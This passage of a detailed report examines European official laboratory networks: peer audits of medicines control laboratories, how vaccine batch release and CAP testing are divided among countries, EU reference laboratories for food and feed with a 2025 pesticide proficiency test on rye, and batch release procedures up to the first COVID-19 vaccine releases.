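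In the network's mission statement, the EDQM describes the goal as mutual recognition "within the European Union" of tests that OMCLs carry out at national level. Associate members outside Europe do not gain this recognition by passing an audit.

The terms of reference are a network's internal rules and cannot override national law. EU legislation obliges countries to accept each other's batch certificates for vaccines and blood products. For most other medicines, an authority that accepts a foreign result mainly agrees not to repeat the measurement, and it still has to decide how to act on the result. In Denmark, if a test raises the question of a recall, the laboratory hands the case to a separate unit, which also considers whether the country would still have enough of the medicine. Two countries could therefore accept the same finding of 92% and act differently if only one has a substitute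 on the market.

### Do peers go easy on each other?

If an auditor is hard on another laboratory, that laboratory's staff may audit the auditor's own laboratory a few years later. The same people also meet every year and work together on other projects. Every OMCL saves work by relying on the others, so nobody gains much from discovering that a colleague's laboratory is weak.

The network has some protection against this. The EDQM's coordinator belongs to no national laboratory, and a laboratory cannot get its attestation just by promising to fix a problem. In a joint audit, the accreditor's assessors can compare their findings with those of the peer auditors. AFNOR, a French certification body, regularly audits the EDQM's coordination of the quality programme. Proficiency tests probably offer the best protection, because a laboratory's z-score is calculated from its test results and does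 not depend on an auditor's judgement.

The WHO prefers joint audits to accreditation alone, which is also some evidence that the audits are rigorous. But the EDQM advises the WHO on laboratory testing, so the WHO's view is not entirely independent.

The clearest sign of leniency is that laboratories often kept using the audit logo after their attestation had expired and before they renewed it, as 許 and colleagues report. The gap averaged nine months between 2015 and 2023. The scheme itself caused some of this delay, since a laboratory had to wait for its audit and then complete the remedies. In 2024 the EDQM proposed counting the attestation's four years from the closing meeting instead of the attestation date, cutting the time for remedies from eight months to six, and letting laboratories apply for their next audit earlier. It seems to have made the first change, because Austria's attestation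 expires in December 2028, four years after the audit but only three and a half after the EDQM issued it.

It is much harder to find a laboratory that lost its standing because of poor measurements. The three suspended laboratories are in Russia and Belarus, and 許 and colleagues give the reason only as "special factors". The reason seems more likely to be political than technical. 鄧 and 侯 mention that the network's recently revised documents provide for announcing which members and observers do not comply, which would at least make failures easier to see.

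The numbers do not show how strict the audits are either. The network had completed 239 audits by the end of 2023, yet its attestations had reached only number 206 by June 2025. Failed audits may explain some of the gap, but surveillance audits or audits from before the numbering began could explain the rest. The EDQM keeps the audit reports in its archive, and confidentiality rules apply to joint audits, so an outsider cannot tell whether few laboratories fail because they are good or because their auditors are lenient. Confidentiality makes staff more likely to show auditors a problem, since it will not appear in the press. But the network could publish the number and seriousness of its findings each year without naming any laboratory, which would give outsiders a much better basis for judging the audits.

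## Dividing the work among medicines laboratories of unequal size

Even when laboratories accept each other's results, someone has to decide which of them does each test. The medicines network cannot divide the work equally, because some of its laboratories have far more staff and equipment than others and a few countries have no laboratory.

The CAP programme is a yearly round of sampling and testing for centrally authorised products, the medicines that the EU authorises for all its members at once. EMA's *20 years of Sampling and Testing of Centrally Authorised Products* lists the "testing operations" each country carried out, where one operation covers one product in one form and strength. France's medicines agency, ANSM (2021), has published each country's share of the vaccine batches that Europe's public laboratories release. The work falls very differently in the two cases:

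| Country | Operations in the regular CAP programme, 2017 (total 54) | Share of vaccine batches released, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 7 | 35.4% |
| Belgium | 1 | 23.4% |
| Netherlands | 1 | 13.9% |
| Germany | 6 | 12.3% |
| Austria | 2 | 6.6% |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 3.0% |
| Italy | 1 | 2.4% |
| Norway | 3 | 1.4% |
| Denmark | 4 | 0.1% |
| Czechia | 4 | not listed |
| Spain | 1 | not listed |

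In the programme for testing centrally authorised products (CAP), 19 countries carried out one or two operations each, while Luxembourg and Slovakia carried out none. Malta, Iceland and Liechtenstein have no laboratory. Vaccine release is much more concentrated, with five countries handling 92% of the batches. Population explains little of this, since Belgium has about a quarter as many people as Spain.

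Even the French laboratory, the busiest for vaccines, depends on the others. It released 39% of the vaccine batches sold in France in 2020, and the Dutch laboratory released 24%.

### Who gets which job

Participation in the CAP programme is voluntary and open to any laboratory in the EU or the wider European Economic Area, within its technical competence. The organisers try to involve as many laboratories as possible. Sixteen countries did some of the testing in 1999–2000 and 26 did in 2017, partly because the EU had grown. Over the same period, the combined share of France and Germany fell from 29% to 24%.

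One laboratory tests each chemical medicine or insulin, but two test every other biological medicine. The network introduced the second test so that its members would gain confidence in each other's results, and kept it because biological tests are complex and their results vary more. But the second test uses scarce capacity. The laboratories could test only 15 to 20 biological products a year, which the EMA considered too few because the number of authorised products had grown since 1999 while the number tested had not. Using one laboratory per product could nearly double the number of biological products tested, but there would be no second result that might expose a mistake.

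Small laboratories can take a larger part where the work is repetitive. For generics (copies of a medicine whose patent has expired), the network writes one test protocol and applies it to all the centrally authorised versions. When Estonia's and Germany's laboratories shared the work on telmisartan, a blood pressure medicine, in 2014, Estonia's did three operations and Germany's did five. When Estonia's shared the work on repaglinide, a diabetes medicine, with France's in 2016, it did three and France's did four.

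For vaccines, the manufacturer chooses the laboratory. The laboratory must agree, have the competence and capacity, and comply with ISO/IEC 17025 under external audit (Milne, Wagner and colleagues, 2023, *Independent control of COVID-19 vaccines by EU Official Control Authority Batch Release*). In July 2020 the network gave the makers of COVID-19 vaccines a competency list based on test techniques to help them find laboratories with the right skills.

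A company would gain little by picking the laboratory it expected to be most lenient, because the member states agree on which tests every laboratory must run and the marketing authorisation sets the limits. Companies are more likely to keep choosing experienced laboratories, which then gain still more experience.

### Specialised centres, and a second laboratory for each vaccine

Testing methods have become more complex and often need expensive new equipment. EDQM's *OMCL Annual Meeting 2021* (2021) gives this as the reason the network now does some of its work in specialised centres. Experience also matters. Milne and colleagues warn that a technical error can make a good batch fail a biological test, especially in a laboratory that lacks the right technology or practice.

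A high volume of work helps to justify the cost of setting up to test a vaccine. When the French laboratory adopts a manufacturer's methods for testing a vaccine, the agency's statistics unit oversees a strict validation protocol, according to ANSM (2022). In 2021 the laboratory released 278 finished batches of Prevenar 13, a pneumococcal vaccine, and 207 batches of its single-strain components. A laboratory that handled five batches a year would need much the same instruments, training and validation.

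The network recommends that at least two laboratories prepare to test each vaccine, although only one tests any given batch. The second laboratory is mainly a backup, because setting up the methods for a new vaccine normally takes 12 to 18 months. If the only qualified laboratory had a fire or lost its key staff, nobody could issue certificates for that vaccine until another had set up the methods, unless the network used emergency measures. A second laboratory can also share a heavy workload, and makes it more likely that at least one will be ready when regulators authorise the vaccine.

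If two laboratories were each out of action 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both would be out at once only 0.25% of the time. But some problems affect every laboratory at once. During the pandemic, OMCLs had to look for other suppliers of pipette tips, plates and cell growth medium because demand had risen worldwide. A second laboratory offers little protection against such a shortage.

The two laboratories can start at different times. In the staggered approach that Milne describes, both attend the meetings with the manufacturer, but one sets up the method first and then helps to train the other. The second laboratory can visit the first to watch the method in use. It still has to buy the equipment and test some batches to stay in practice.

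### Building a new specialism: gene therapy

Many gene therapies use a harmless virus, adeno-associated virus (AAV), to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Few public laboratories have the resources to develop all the tests for these products alone. The network therefore set up a Gene Therapy Working Group, which the EDQM says is meant to save time and resources by sharing knowledge and technologies. In 2023 the group had eleven member laboratories and held its thirteenth annual meeting, so it probably began around 2011.

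The group develops a method, has several laboratories validate it together and publishes the results for others to use. It began with a method for measuring viral genome titre, the number of copies of the virus's genetic material in a given volume, which doctors use to dose AAV therapies. Ridoux and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a qPCR method for determination of viral genome titres*, argue that a common method would make it easier to compare the doses used in the clinic with the results of later quality control.

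Their method, quantitative PCR, copies a piece of DNA in repeated cycles, roughly doubling the amount each time, and records how many cycles it takes to reach a set level. If a laboratory's sample preparation shifts the result by one cycle, the laboratory will report about twice or half the true titre, and anyone who relies on that figure could misjudge the dose by the same factor.

In December 2024 the EDQM announced the results of a second study, on a method that uses antibodies to count virus particles. The count includes empty shells that contain no gene, so laboratories need both methods to work out what share of the particles are full. If a product has 10 trillion particles per millilitre but only 4 trillion genomes, about 40% of the particles are full. The rest expose the patient to virus protein without delivering the treatment.

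The group also finished a white paper in 2023 on the challenges of testing gene therapies within the network. Even with a validated method, laboratories still have to pay for instruments and staff. At the 2021 annual meeting they agreed to promote gene therapy testing only "subject to necessary investments in equipment and human resources".

Testing biosimilars together also took several years to set up. In 2014 the advisory group for the CAP programme discussed the idea, and volunteers began comparing the manufacturers' methods for one medicine, filgrastim, with the Pharmacopoeia's. They then ran a feasibility study and wrote a protocol, and the EMA and the EDQM planned the first routine projects for 2019 onwards.

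The wider network also sends experts on training visits to individual laboratories. According to the EDQM, it organised only 28 training visits and tutorials between 1997 and the end of 2023, so most learning probably happens in joint studies, courses and informal contacts.

### What Denmark's laboratory does itself

Denmark's laboratory had 39 employees in 2024, compared with about 27 in North Macedonia's. According to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2024* (2025), it checked 201 finished products that year, though some checks covered only labels or documents. Its chemists analysed common medicines such as the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin and screened 17 valsartan products for nitrosamines. Its biologists used living cells to measure potency in several CAP studies. The laboratory also helped to assign the content value of a new filgrastim reference standard, which the organisers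 calculated from three laboratories' results.

The Danish laboratory sent 11 finished products to another official medicines control laboratory (OMCL) for analysis under the arrangement for medicines that several countries have authorised together. When such a product comes from the Danish market, the Danish laboratory asks for an extra sample and checks the label while the other laboratory does the chemistry, because a foreign chemist can measure the drug content but may not notice a mistake in the Danish text. For vaccines, Denmark presumably relies almost entirely on foreign certificates, given its 0.1% share of batch release.

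In return, Denmark tested radiopharmaceuticals for the whole network. Hospitals use these radioactive medicines mainly for scans. Many contain technetium-99m, which loses half its radioactivity in about six hours, so hospitals prepare the doses themselves from kits. The Danish team measured the purity of the prepared product and checked that the manufacturer's instructions to hospitals matched the procedure it used in its own tests. No other OMCL had the facilities and skills for this work. The team took requests from other laboratories and shared all its results with them.

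### The costs of relying on one laboratory

The team had two technicians and three chemists. In August 2024 the laboratory learned that the Danish government was cutting 1,000 posts across the civil service, and the testing of radiopharmaceuticals ended on 1 January 2025. One country's cuts thus ended a service that five people provided to a network of more than 40 countries, with about four months' notice. A laboratory normally needs much longer than that to set up the tests for one new vaccine.

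Over the previous three years, 15% of the Danish team's controls had found an out-of-specification result. In the network's shared programme for medicines that several countries had authorised together, the figure for 2023 was 3.4% of projects. The two groups are not directly comparable, since the Danish team chose many of its samples according to risk, but the difference suggests that its tests were needed. Denmark can still check documents and labels and help inspectors who visit manufacturers, but these checks don't test the medicine itself.

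Specialisation can also weaken the laboratories that send their samples elsewhere. Staff who stop using a technique get worse at judging another laboratory's results and cannot take over in an emergency. Denmark's laboratory seems aware of this risk. In 2024 it ran a simple test of how well 13 suppositories and similar products break up, partly to use new equipment and "maintain testing experience". All 13 passed, so a planner who judged the project only by the defects it found would probably have cancelled it.

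Laboratories in rich countries do most of the vaccine release work. The five countries that released the most batches in 2020 were all in western Europe, while Poland and Bulgaria, the only countries from the EU's eastern enlargements on the French list, together released 1.1%. Poorer states can rely on certificates from the best-equipped laboratories without buying the equipment themselves, but they have little chance to build the same expertise and depend on a few governments to keep paying for it.

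The CAP programme spreads work widely, which probably helps here. This may be less efficient than giving everything to a few large centres, but it gives staff in smaller laboratories regular practice with unfamiliar products. The network could do the same for vaccines by encouraging companies to choose a less experienced second laboratory.

### What changed when the United Kingdom left

The UK's laboratory for biological medicines, the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC), began losing work before the country left the EU. Donatantonio (2019) told the board of the UK medicines regulator in *NIBSC Highlights from 2018/19* that the laboratory's batch release work for vaccines and blood products had fallen by 46% compared with 2017. Its income had fallen too. NIBSC issued 4,466 batch release certificates in the year to March 2019. The whole network granted over 26,000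 in 2018, according to EDQM's *OMCL Network discusses strategy and reviews past year’s activity at annual meeting* (2019), although the two counts may not cover the same products.

Manufacturers had good reason to move early, because they needed another laboratory ready before British certificates lost their validity in the EU, and nobody knew exactly when that would happen. Uncertainty could also bring in extra work for a time. NIBSC ran 40% more tests on plasma pools, the mixed donations from which companies make blood products, in March 2019 than a year earlier, but the number then dropped sharply.

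The UK's operations in the CAP programme had also fallen, from eight in 1999–2000 to one in 2017. This decline began long before the 2016 referendum, so the UK's departure from the EU cannot explain most of it.

From January 2021, NIBSC was outside the mutual recognition system, although its scientists and methods had not changed. A memorandum that month made it an observer in the batch release network and restored the exchange of information, but not the recognition of certificates. Recognition would need a formal agreement between the EU and the UK, according to EDQM's *New status of NIBSC (UK) as observer within OCABR network post-Brexit* (2021). NIBSC remains a member of the general network.

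The split brought back some of the duplication the network had removed. NIBSC guidance requires a British certificate for most batches sold in Great Britain, even if an EU laboratory has already released them. For a fixed period, NIBSC would consider the EU certificate when deciding whether to test the batch again or only review its documents. NIBSC can still test batches for the EU market, but only as a subcontractor to an EU laboratory.

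The remaining laboratories seem to have coped with Brexit. The network had discussed the change with vaccine and blood product manufacturers as early as May 2018, according to EDQM's *OMCLs discuss Brexit and updates to medicines’ testing methods at annual meeting* (2018). In 2021 eleven laboratories released about 3,600 batches of other vaccines in addition to the COVID-19 ones. Milne and colleagues report that the pandemic did not delay this work, though they work for the network's secretariat and laboratories and so are partly judging their own performance. The French figures for 2020 show one gap, since about 2% of the vaccine batches sold in France that year were flu vaccines from Britain that came in through an import procedure without the network's certificate.

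## Reference laboratories for food and feed: one expert laboratory above many

Food and feed laboratories work in a hierarchy, whereas medicines laboratories largely decide among themselves who tests what. One EU reference laboratory (EURL), or sometimes a consortium, leads on test methods for a whole field, above the national reference laboratories (NRLs) and the official laboratories. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/625* (2017) sets out each tier's duties.

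### How a method passes down the tiers

Bifenazate is a pesticide that kills mites. Some of it turns into a related compound, bifenazate-diazene, and EU limits apply to the sum of the two. Gas chromatography, a common technique, cannot tell them apart, so the EURL for pesticides that need their own method wrote a simpler procedure. The analyst adds ascorbic acid (vitamin C), which converts the diazene back to bifenazate, and then measures only bifenazate.

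Article 94 (in the articles beginning with *Decision to establish a European Union reference laboratory*) requires an EURL to give the NRLs details of its methods, supply reference materials, train staff and compare the laboratories' results. Article 101 gives the NRLs similar duties towards the official laboratories in their own countries. Where EU rules do not prescribe a method, Article 34 puts recognised international methods and validated EURL methods ahead of national ones.

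A 2025 comparison indicates how widely laboratories had adopted this approach to bifenazate. *Proficiency Test on pesticide residue rye kernels* (Poulsen and Ninga, 2025) describes a test in which the rye contained only the diazene, yet 73 laboratories reported bifenazate because they had used either gas chromatography or the EURL's method. That result would have been acceptable in routine work, where the legal limit covers the sum of the two compounds. But the test's organisers, who belonged to a different EURL, had listed the compounds separately and had to leave both out of the scoring.

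### The legal steps

| Step | Who decides | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Establish an EURL (Article 92) | European Commission | Effective controls depend on good, uniform methods and results |
| Choose its host (Article 93) | European Commission | Public selection; a term of at least five years, or regular review; accreditation; impartiality |
| Designate an NRL (Article 100) | Member state | At least one for each EURL; accreditation; impartiality |
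| Designate an official laboratory (Article 37) | National authority | Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025; enough staff and equipment |

The Commission can inspect an EURL and withdraw its designation if the laboratory no longer meets the conditions. All three tiers normally need national accreditation, but a medicines laboratory can rely on a joint audit by its peers instead.

The Joint Research Centre's *List of EU National Reference Laboratories (NRLs)* names Austria's food safety agency, AGES, as the NRL for feed additives for both Austria and Bulgaria. Malta, which has no medicines laboratory, has its own NRL in this field. One institution can also hold both national and EU roles. AGES's *National Reference Centres & Laboratories* lists many national roles and an EURL role for insects and mites that damage plants.

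The European Commission still designates new EURLs, and in July 2024 it added one for food improvement agents (additives, enzymes and flavourings) through its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1941* (2024). It has also copied the model outside food. Ten EURLs now work on public health under a separate law, and the first six began in January 2025, according to ECDC's *Three new European Union reference laboratories are now operational*. Other EURLs check high-risk diagnostic tests and, unlike the food EURLs, test batches of the products themselves, according to the European Commission's *EU reference laboratories (EURLs)*.

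### A test with 174 pesticides to look for

In October 2024 the EURL for cereals and feed, at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), announced the rye test and published a list of 174 pesticides that participants had to look for, plus 62 optional ones. NRLs and official laboratories that test cereals for pesticides had to take part. 151 laboratories from 29 countries in the EU and its close trading partners signed up, and 150 sent results.

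The rye came from a Danish field, where growers had sprayed it with 20 pesticides. The organisers added ten more treatments in the laboratory, some because the field residues were too low. They checked that the grain was uniform from bottle to bottle and shipped frozen 100-gram portions on 27 January 2025. Participants knew which pesticides might be in the rye but not which ones were. They had five weeks to report and could not discuss the test with each other.

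For each pesticide, the assigned value was an average of the participants' results, calculated so that extreme values had little influence. The organisers set the standard deviation for the z-score at 25% of that value. Azoxystrobin, a common fungicide, had an assigned value of 0.059 mg per kilogram, and a result could differ from it by about half, falling anywhere between about 0.030 and 0.088, and still be acceptable. That range would be far too wide for amoxicillin powder, but here the analysts were looking for a few hundredths of a milligram in a kilogram of grain. A laboratory that looked for a pesticide and missed it received a z-score of −4.

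Overall, 91% of the results were acceptable, but the figures for individual pesticides were less even:

| Pesticide | Laboratories that looked for it (of 150) | Laboratories that looked but missed it | Acceptable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azoxystrobin | 143 | 0 | 96% |
| Tau-fluvalinate | 133 | 7 | 89% |
| Spirotetramat-enol | 98 | 12 | 77% |
| Mefentrifluconazole | 84 | 12 | 79% |

Mefentrifluconazole, a fungicide that the EU approved in 2019, was new to the compulsory list, and only 72 of the 150 laboratories found it. More than half would have missed it in an ordinary rye sample, mostly because they did not test for it. The 91% figure excludes those laboratories, so it does not reflect these misses.

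Some failures seem to have been reporting errors rather than problems with the chemistry. One laboratory found 18 of the 19 compulsory pesticides in the rye but got no acceptable scores because its figures were about a thousand times too high. It had probably reported them in micrograms instead of milligrams.

To reach the top category, a laboratory had to look for at least 90% of the compulsory pesticides, find at least 17 of the 19 present and report none that were absent. Only 58% did so, down from 73% in 2023. The NRLs, which are supposed to guide the others, did little better. Poulsen and Ninga list 35 participants as NRLs, of which 21 (60%) reached the top category. Three of the other 14 test for only a small part of the list, and excluding them raises the share to 66%. But another NRL looked for every compulsory pesticide and missed at least nine of the residues in the rye. An official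 laboratory in that country might well know more about pesticides in cereals than its NRL does.

The EURL did not decide the right answers either. Its own measurements of the herbicide aclonifen averaged 0.31 mg/kg in one check and 0.36 in another, but the assigned value was the participants' average, 0.25. If the EURL was closer to the truth, laboratories got good scores for results that were a fifth to a third too low. Most participants used versions of the same extraction method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

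### What happens to a laboratory that fails

NRLs have the usual duty to investigate bad results, and they also face a formal procedure if they underperform. An NRL counts as underperforming if, in at least two of the last four tests, it did not take part, looked for fewer than 90% of the compulsory pesticides or found fewer than 90% of those present.

A separate rule for accuracy uses the average of a laboratory's squared z-scores, and the squaring makes large errors count heavily. A single missed pesticide adds 16 to the total, so a laboratory with 19 results gets an average of at least 0.8 from that one mistake. An NRL that scores above 3 in two consecutive tests counts as underperforming. In the rye test, five of the 87 top-category laboratories from the EU and its partner countries scored 3 or more, including one NRL.

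In the first phase of the procedure, the EURL looks for the cause, visits the NRL and trains its staff if necessary, and repeats the test if it can. If the results are still poor, the EURL reports the NRL to the Commission, which tells the national authority to act. Under Article 39, the authority must withdraw a laboratory's designation if an audit confirms poor performance in these tests and the laboratory fails to correct it in time.

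The NRL follows up with official laboratories. It can ask the EURL for the code numbers of its country's laboratories and see how each one did. The published report identifies laboratories only by code, so outsiders cannot check whether a weak laboratory improved or lost its role. The Commission, however, sees every name, which is an advantage over the medicines network's confidential peer audits.

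### A second opinion for the food business

A business can lose a whole shipment because of a wrong result, so Article 35 gives it the right to a second expert opinion at its own expense. At a minimum, another qualified expert can review the documents on the sampling and analysis. If the business asks and a second analysis is feasible, the authority must also take enough material for one. It may not be feasible if the food spoils quickly, there is too little of it or the contamination is very uneven.

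The two kinds of review catch different mistakes. An expert reading the documents could spot a thousandfold error in the units, but would probably need a new measurement to discover that an instrument was contaminated. If the authority and the business still disagree, a member state may let the business pay for a further review and, where appropriate, a new test by another official laboratory. These reviews do not stop the authority from acting at once on a risk, so a company cannot keep suspect food on sale just by requesting one.

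### Hierarchy compared with a network of equals

In the food system, the EURL has most of the expertise on methods, although it draws on other laboratories. DTU's advisers on the rye test, for example, came from laboratories in Germany, Spain, Ireland, Sweden and elsewhere. Medicines laboratories share leadership more widely, which gives more of them a chance to become experts but may make it harder for a country with a question to know whom to ask.

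An EURL has limited power to overrule the laboratories below it. It can recommend a method, expose a laboratory's poor results, report an NRL to the Commission, and confirm a diagnosis during an outbreak of animal disease. But it has no general power to overturn an official laboratory's finding on a particular sample, and each government chooses its own NRLs. The EDQM has even less authority over medicines laboratories, since its main sanction is to withhold an attestation.

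The food system can issue a new method faster because an EURL does not need the kind of unanimous vote required to adopt a Pharmacopoeia text. An EURL whose accreditation has a flexible scope can also use a new method once it has validated the method itself, without waiting for the accreditor to assess it.

The delay comes at the level below the reference laboratory, where dozens of laboratories have to buy materials, train staff and extend their accreditation. Article 42 helps a little by letting an authority temporarily designate a laboratory that is not yet accredited for a method, either when the method is newly required or in an emergency, if the laboratory is already accredited for a similar one. The designation lasts a year, and the authority can renew it once. Even so, six years after the EU approved mefentrifluconazole, most official laboratories in the rye test could not find it.

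A proficiency test can reveal such a gap before it matters. In 2025 the EURL for food contact materials tested how prepared laboratories were to measure six PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals. The samples were in methanol, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Report of the EURL FCM proficiency test FCM-25/01*, so the test could not show whether laboratories could also extract the chemicals from packaging.

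### When the host of three reference laboratories withdrew

A hierarchy of laboratories depends heavily on the one at the top. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, had hosted three EURLs since 2006, covering heavy metals, mycotoxins (poisons from moulds) and polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, which form when food is smoked or burnt. The JRC announced that it would stop hosting them from January 2018. It explained that the Commission's president did not want the Commission to do work that member states could do, according to FoodNavigator's *JRC drops rights to host three EURLs from next year* (2017). In about ten years the three laboratories had run more than 80 proficiency tests, made around 250 reference materials and validated 16 methods.

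The Commission opened the competition for new hosts on 23 January 2017 and wanted them to start in January 2018, but it named them only on 8 February 2018, in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/192* (2018). DTU took on metals and the chemicals that form during processing. RIKILT, a Dutch institute that is now part of Wageningen Food Safety Research, took on mycotoxins from 1 March. There may have been no gap in practice, since Wageningen Food Safety Research's *EURL mycotoxins & plant toxins* describes the JRC as the host until then. But weeks before it was due to start, DTU told FoodNavigator that it was still discussing its work programme with the Commission (*RIKILT, DTU Food and CVUA Freiburg to take over JRC EURL responsibilities*, 2018).

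The system kept its legal duties, its NRLs and the methods that the JRC had already validated. Both new hosts had experience running other EURLs. The Commission also used the change to fill gaps, extending the heavy metals role to all metals and to nitrogen compounds such as nitrates, and adding plant toxins to the mycotoxin role. There were no NRLs for plant toxins yet, so the Commission asked member states to appoint some. RIKILT planned to spend the first year working with the new laboratories to set up a method for one group of these toxins.

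The loss of expertise is harder to measure. The JRC's staff had a decade of experience in these fields and worked at a site in Geel, Belgium, that specialised in reference materials. A new host can take over the written methods, but not necessarily the people who know why a method fails on a difficult sample. Still, the handover went much better than the end of Denmark's testing of radioactive medicines. The Commission had more time, capable candidates and a legal framework for appointing a successor.

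The new arrangement also concentrated the work at DTU, which already hosted the EURLs for pesticides in cereals and for antimicrobial resistance and now had four. A budget cut at one Danish university could therefore weaken central support for four fields of food control across Europe.

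## Testing each vaccine and blood product batch once for all of Europe

European countries rely on each other's testing much more for vaccines and medicines made from human blood than for food. When one public laboratory has examined a batch before sale, the other countries accept the result. The EU calls this Official Control Authority Batch Release (OCABR), or batch release for short. These products get special treatment because they are made from biological material and can vary from one batch to the next.

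### What the law requires

The current rule, Article 114 of Directive 2001/83/EC (*TITLE XI SUPERVISION AND SANCTIONS*, 2020), keeps the main terms of the 1989 directives. A member state may require an examination of each batch of a blood product or of certain vaccines, unless another member state has already passed that batch.

EU states can choose whether to require batch release, and most do for vaccines. Patients in states that don't require it probably benefit anyway, because manufacturers rarely send a whole batch to one country.

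For vaccines, the duty to accept foreign results covers only batches made in another member state, so a country can insist on examining vaccines from its own factories. Its laboratory normally does so, according to EDQM's *EU Administrative Procedure for Official Control Authority Batch Release* (2024), the working rules for applying Article 114. The country may instead accept a foreign certificate. Article 114 sets no such limit for blood products.

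Switzerland and Israel take part through formal agreements with the EU. According to EDQM's *Human Biologicals (OCABR)*, Switzerland's agreement covers vaccines and blood products, while Israel's covers only vaccines.

### From the factory to the market

A company with a new vaccine should approach a laboratory at least a year before it applies for authorisation. Once the laboratory agrees to do the work, the company gives it the test methods, details of the reference standards and the relevant parts of the authorisation.

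The company then sends samples from each batch, with a protocol that records how it made and tested the batch. The laboratory runs a short list of tests that the network has agreed on for that type of product. For an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19, the list covers appearance, identity, potency and integrity (whether the mRNA molecules are intact).

In May 2025 the network decided to be more specific in future guidelines for mRNA vaccines, because a word like "potency" can stand for several measurements, 鄧 and 侯 report. For a combined COVID-19 and influenza vaccine, the laboratory will measure the amount or ratio of each mRNA, the total mRNA, and how much of it is enclosed in the fatty particles that carry it into cells. The network also plans a single guideline for all mRNA vaccines that use such particles, since they are made and tested in much the same way for each disease. A new vaccine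 of this kind would no longer need its own guideline.

Before a blood product is finished, a public laboratory tests each pool of donated plasma used to make it for signs of viruses such as HIV and hepatitis C. The EDQM reports that the laboratories screened about 12,460 pools in 2023, slightly more than the number of finished batches they evaluated.

The laboratory also reviews the protocol, which is its only check on the properties it doesn't measure itself. If its own results and the protocol both meet the specification, it issues a certificate that identifies the batch and gives the number of containers and the expiry date. The company sends a copy to the authority in each country where it wants to sell any of the batch, and says how many containers it will sell there and when. The company can start selling if the authority raises no objection within seven working days. The authority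 isn't allowed to reopen the examination, so it presumably objects mainly to problems such as a batch number that doesn't match.

Norway is an example of how the exchange works for a small country. Its medicines laboratory had 22 staff at the time of the 2025 meeting. In 2024 the laboratory tested 174 vaccine batches from five manufacturers for the European system and the WHO. That year, Norway admitted 188 vaccine batches and 343 batches of blood products to its market.

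### Testing at the same time as the manufacturer

The law allows 60 days for the examination, but laboratories normally issue the certificate within one to seven working days of receiving the completed protocol, according to Milne and colleagues. They can do this because they test in parallel with the company, which sends samples as soon as it begins its own quality tests. By the time the company has finished the protocol, the laboratory has its results and only needs to review the documents.

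If the company's tests take five weeks and the laboratory's take four, parallel testing lets the review start after five weeks, instead of the nine it would take if the laboratory waited for the company to finish. The laboratory's analysts also usually finish measuring before they see the company's figures, which makes their results more independent.

The range of one to seven days doesn't include the laboratory's testing time, which may partly explain why an expert at the 2025 meeting said that batch release often took longer than 60 days. Article 114 counts the 60 days from the arrival of the samples, whereas the EDQM's procedure counts from the day the laboratory has the samples, the protocol and any fee. If the samples arrive on 1 March and the protocol on 10 May, and the laboratory issues the certificate on 14 May, the examination has taken 74 days by Article 114's count and four by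 the EDQM's. Repeat tests and investigations can also cause real delays.

The starting date will matter more if the limit becomes shorter. A draft of the EU's new pharmaceutical law, which the laboratories discussed at that meeting, set a limit of 30 days, let a laboratory extend it to 60 without giving a reason, and encouraged parallel testing. The EU published the final law on 3 December 2026, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). Anyone drafting such a deadline should state which delivery it is counted from.

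### When a batch fails

A failed test may be the laboratory's fault. One laboratory measured a vaccine's potency against a reference vaccine that was expected to weaken with age, and corrected its results using the manufacturer's decay factor. In the second half of 2024 a batch failed, and repeated tests did not reveal why. The laboratory then checked its old data and found that its own stock of the reference had not weakened as the manufacturer's had. If a reference is still at full strength but the calculation assumes 90%, an equally strong sample will also appear to be at 90%. The laboratory concluded that the correction had probably caused the failure, and it now calculates the decay factor itself.

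Other failures reflect a problem with the product. At the same meeting, a laboratory said it had refused a batch of a blood product because the potency of von Willebrand factor, a protein that helps blood clot, was below the limit.

When a batch fails, the laboratory notifies the company and sends a confidential notice to named contacts in the network, the EMA and the European Commission. Other member states can ask for the technical details, but the public does not see either notice.

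Parallel testing creates a loophole. A company that hears of a bad result early could withdraw the batch before the examination is complete, and the batch may then not formally count as non-compliant. The company might then submit it to another laboratory. To prevent this, the first laboratory has to tell the whole network about the withdrawal. Because of such withdrawals, counting only formal failures would understate how many batches the system stops.

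*More extensive testing.* The usual short list of tests is called Phase 1. A laboratory, medicines authority or inspectorate can call for additional tests, known as Phase 2, if it has reason to worry about a product. It must give the network its reasons. The EDQM lists these examples:

- a significant change to the manufacturing process, or a new site
- marked inconsistencies in manufacturing
- reports of harm to patients
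- a change in the manufacturer's test procedures
- unexpected variation in test results
- a critical inspection report
- a need to watch one important property for a set period

Phase 2 is temporary. To keep an additional test, the network normally has to revise the guideline for that product. At the 2025 meeting, a speaker from Austria's laboratory suggested using Phase 2 when a manufacturer updates an mRNA vaccine for a new strain, because the new sequence might affect stability.

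A laboratory cannot take back a certificate it has issued for a batch. If a confirmed problem later leads to a recall, the laboratory can issue a nullification notice to tell the company and the network that the certificate should no longer be used to distribute the batch.

Sometimes a discrepancy found in testing leads to a change in the specification rather than the product. In late 2024 laboratories in Belgium and Germany noticed that a freeze-dried vaccine, specified as white to pale pink, was partly pale yellow. Some vials also contained white particles after the vaccine was mixed with water. The manufacturer attributed the colour to light and the particles to cell debris from production. It said its earlier experiments had shown no effect on quality or safety, and in early 2025 it had the specification changed to allow for the yellow colour and the particles.

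The batches had passed their other tests, and the manufacturer found no related reports of harm, so the change may well have been reasonable. But some experts at the meeting noted that the vaccine had looked different in earlier years, which suggested that production was not fully consistent. They also urged caution because the cells were human and young children might receive the vaccine. Changing a specification to fit the product should require at least as much evidence as setting it did.

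### COVID-19 as a stress test

Laboratories usually have 12 to 18 months to prepare, but for the COVID-19 vaccines they had a few months, and in one case only four weeks. The EDQM began mobilising the network in March 2020 and published the lists of tests for the first vaccines that November, before the EU had authorised any of them.

Milne and colleagues give the dates for the first batch of each vaccine:

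| Vaccine | EU authorisation | First protocol from the company | First release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comirnaty (BioNTech/Pfizer) | 21 December 2020 | 21 December 2020 | 22 December 2020 |
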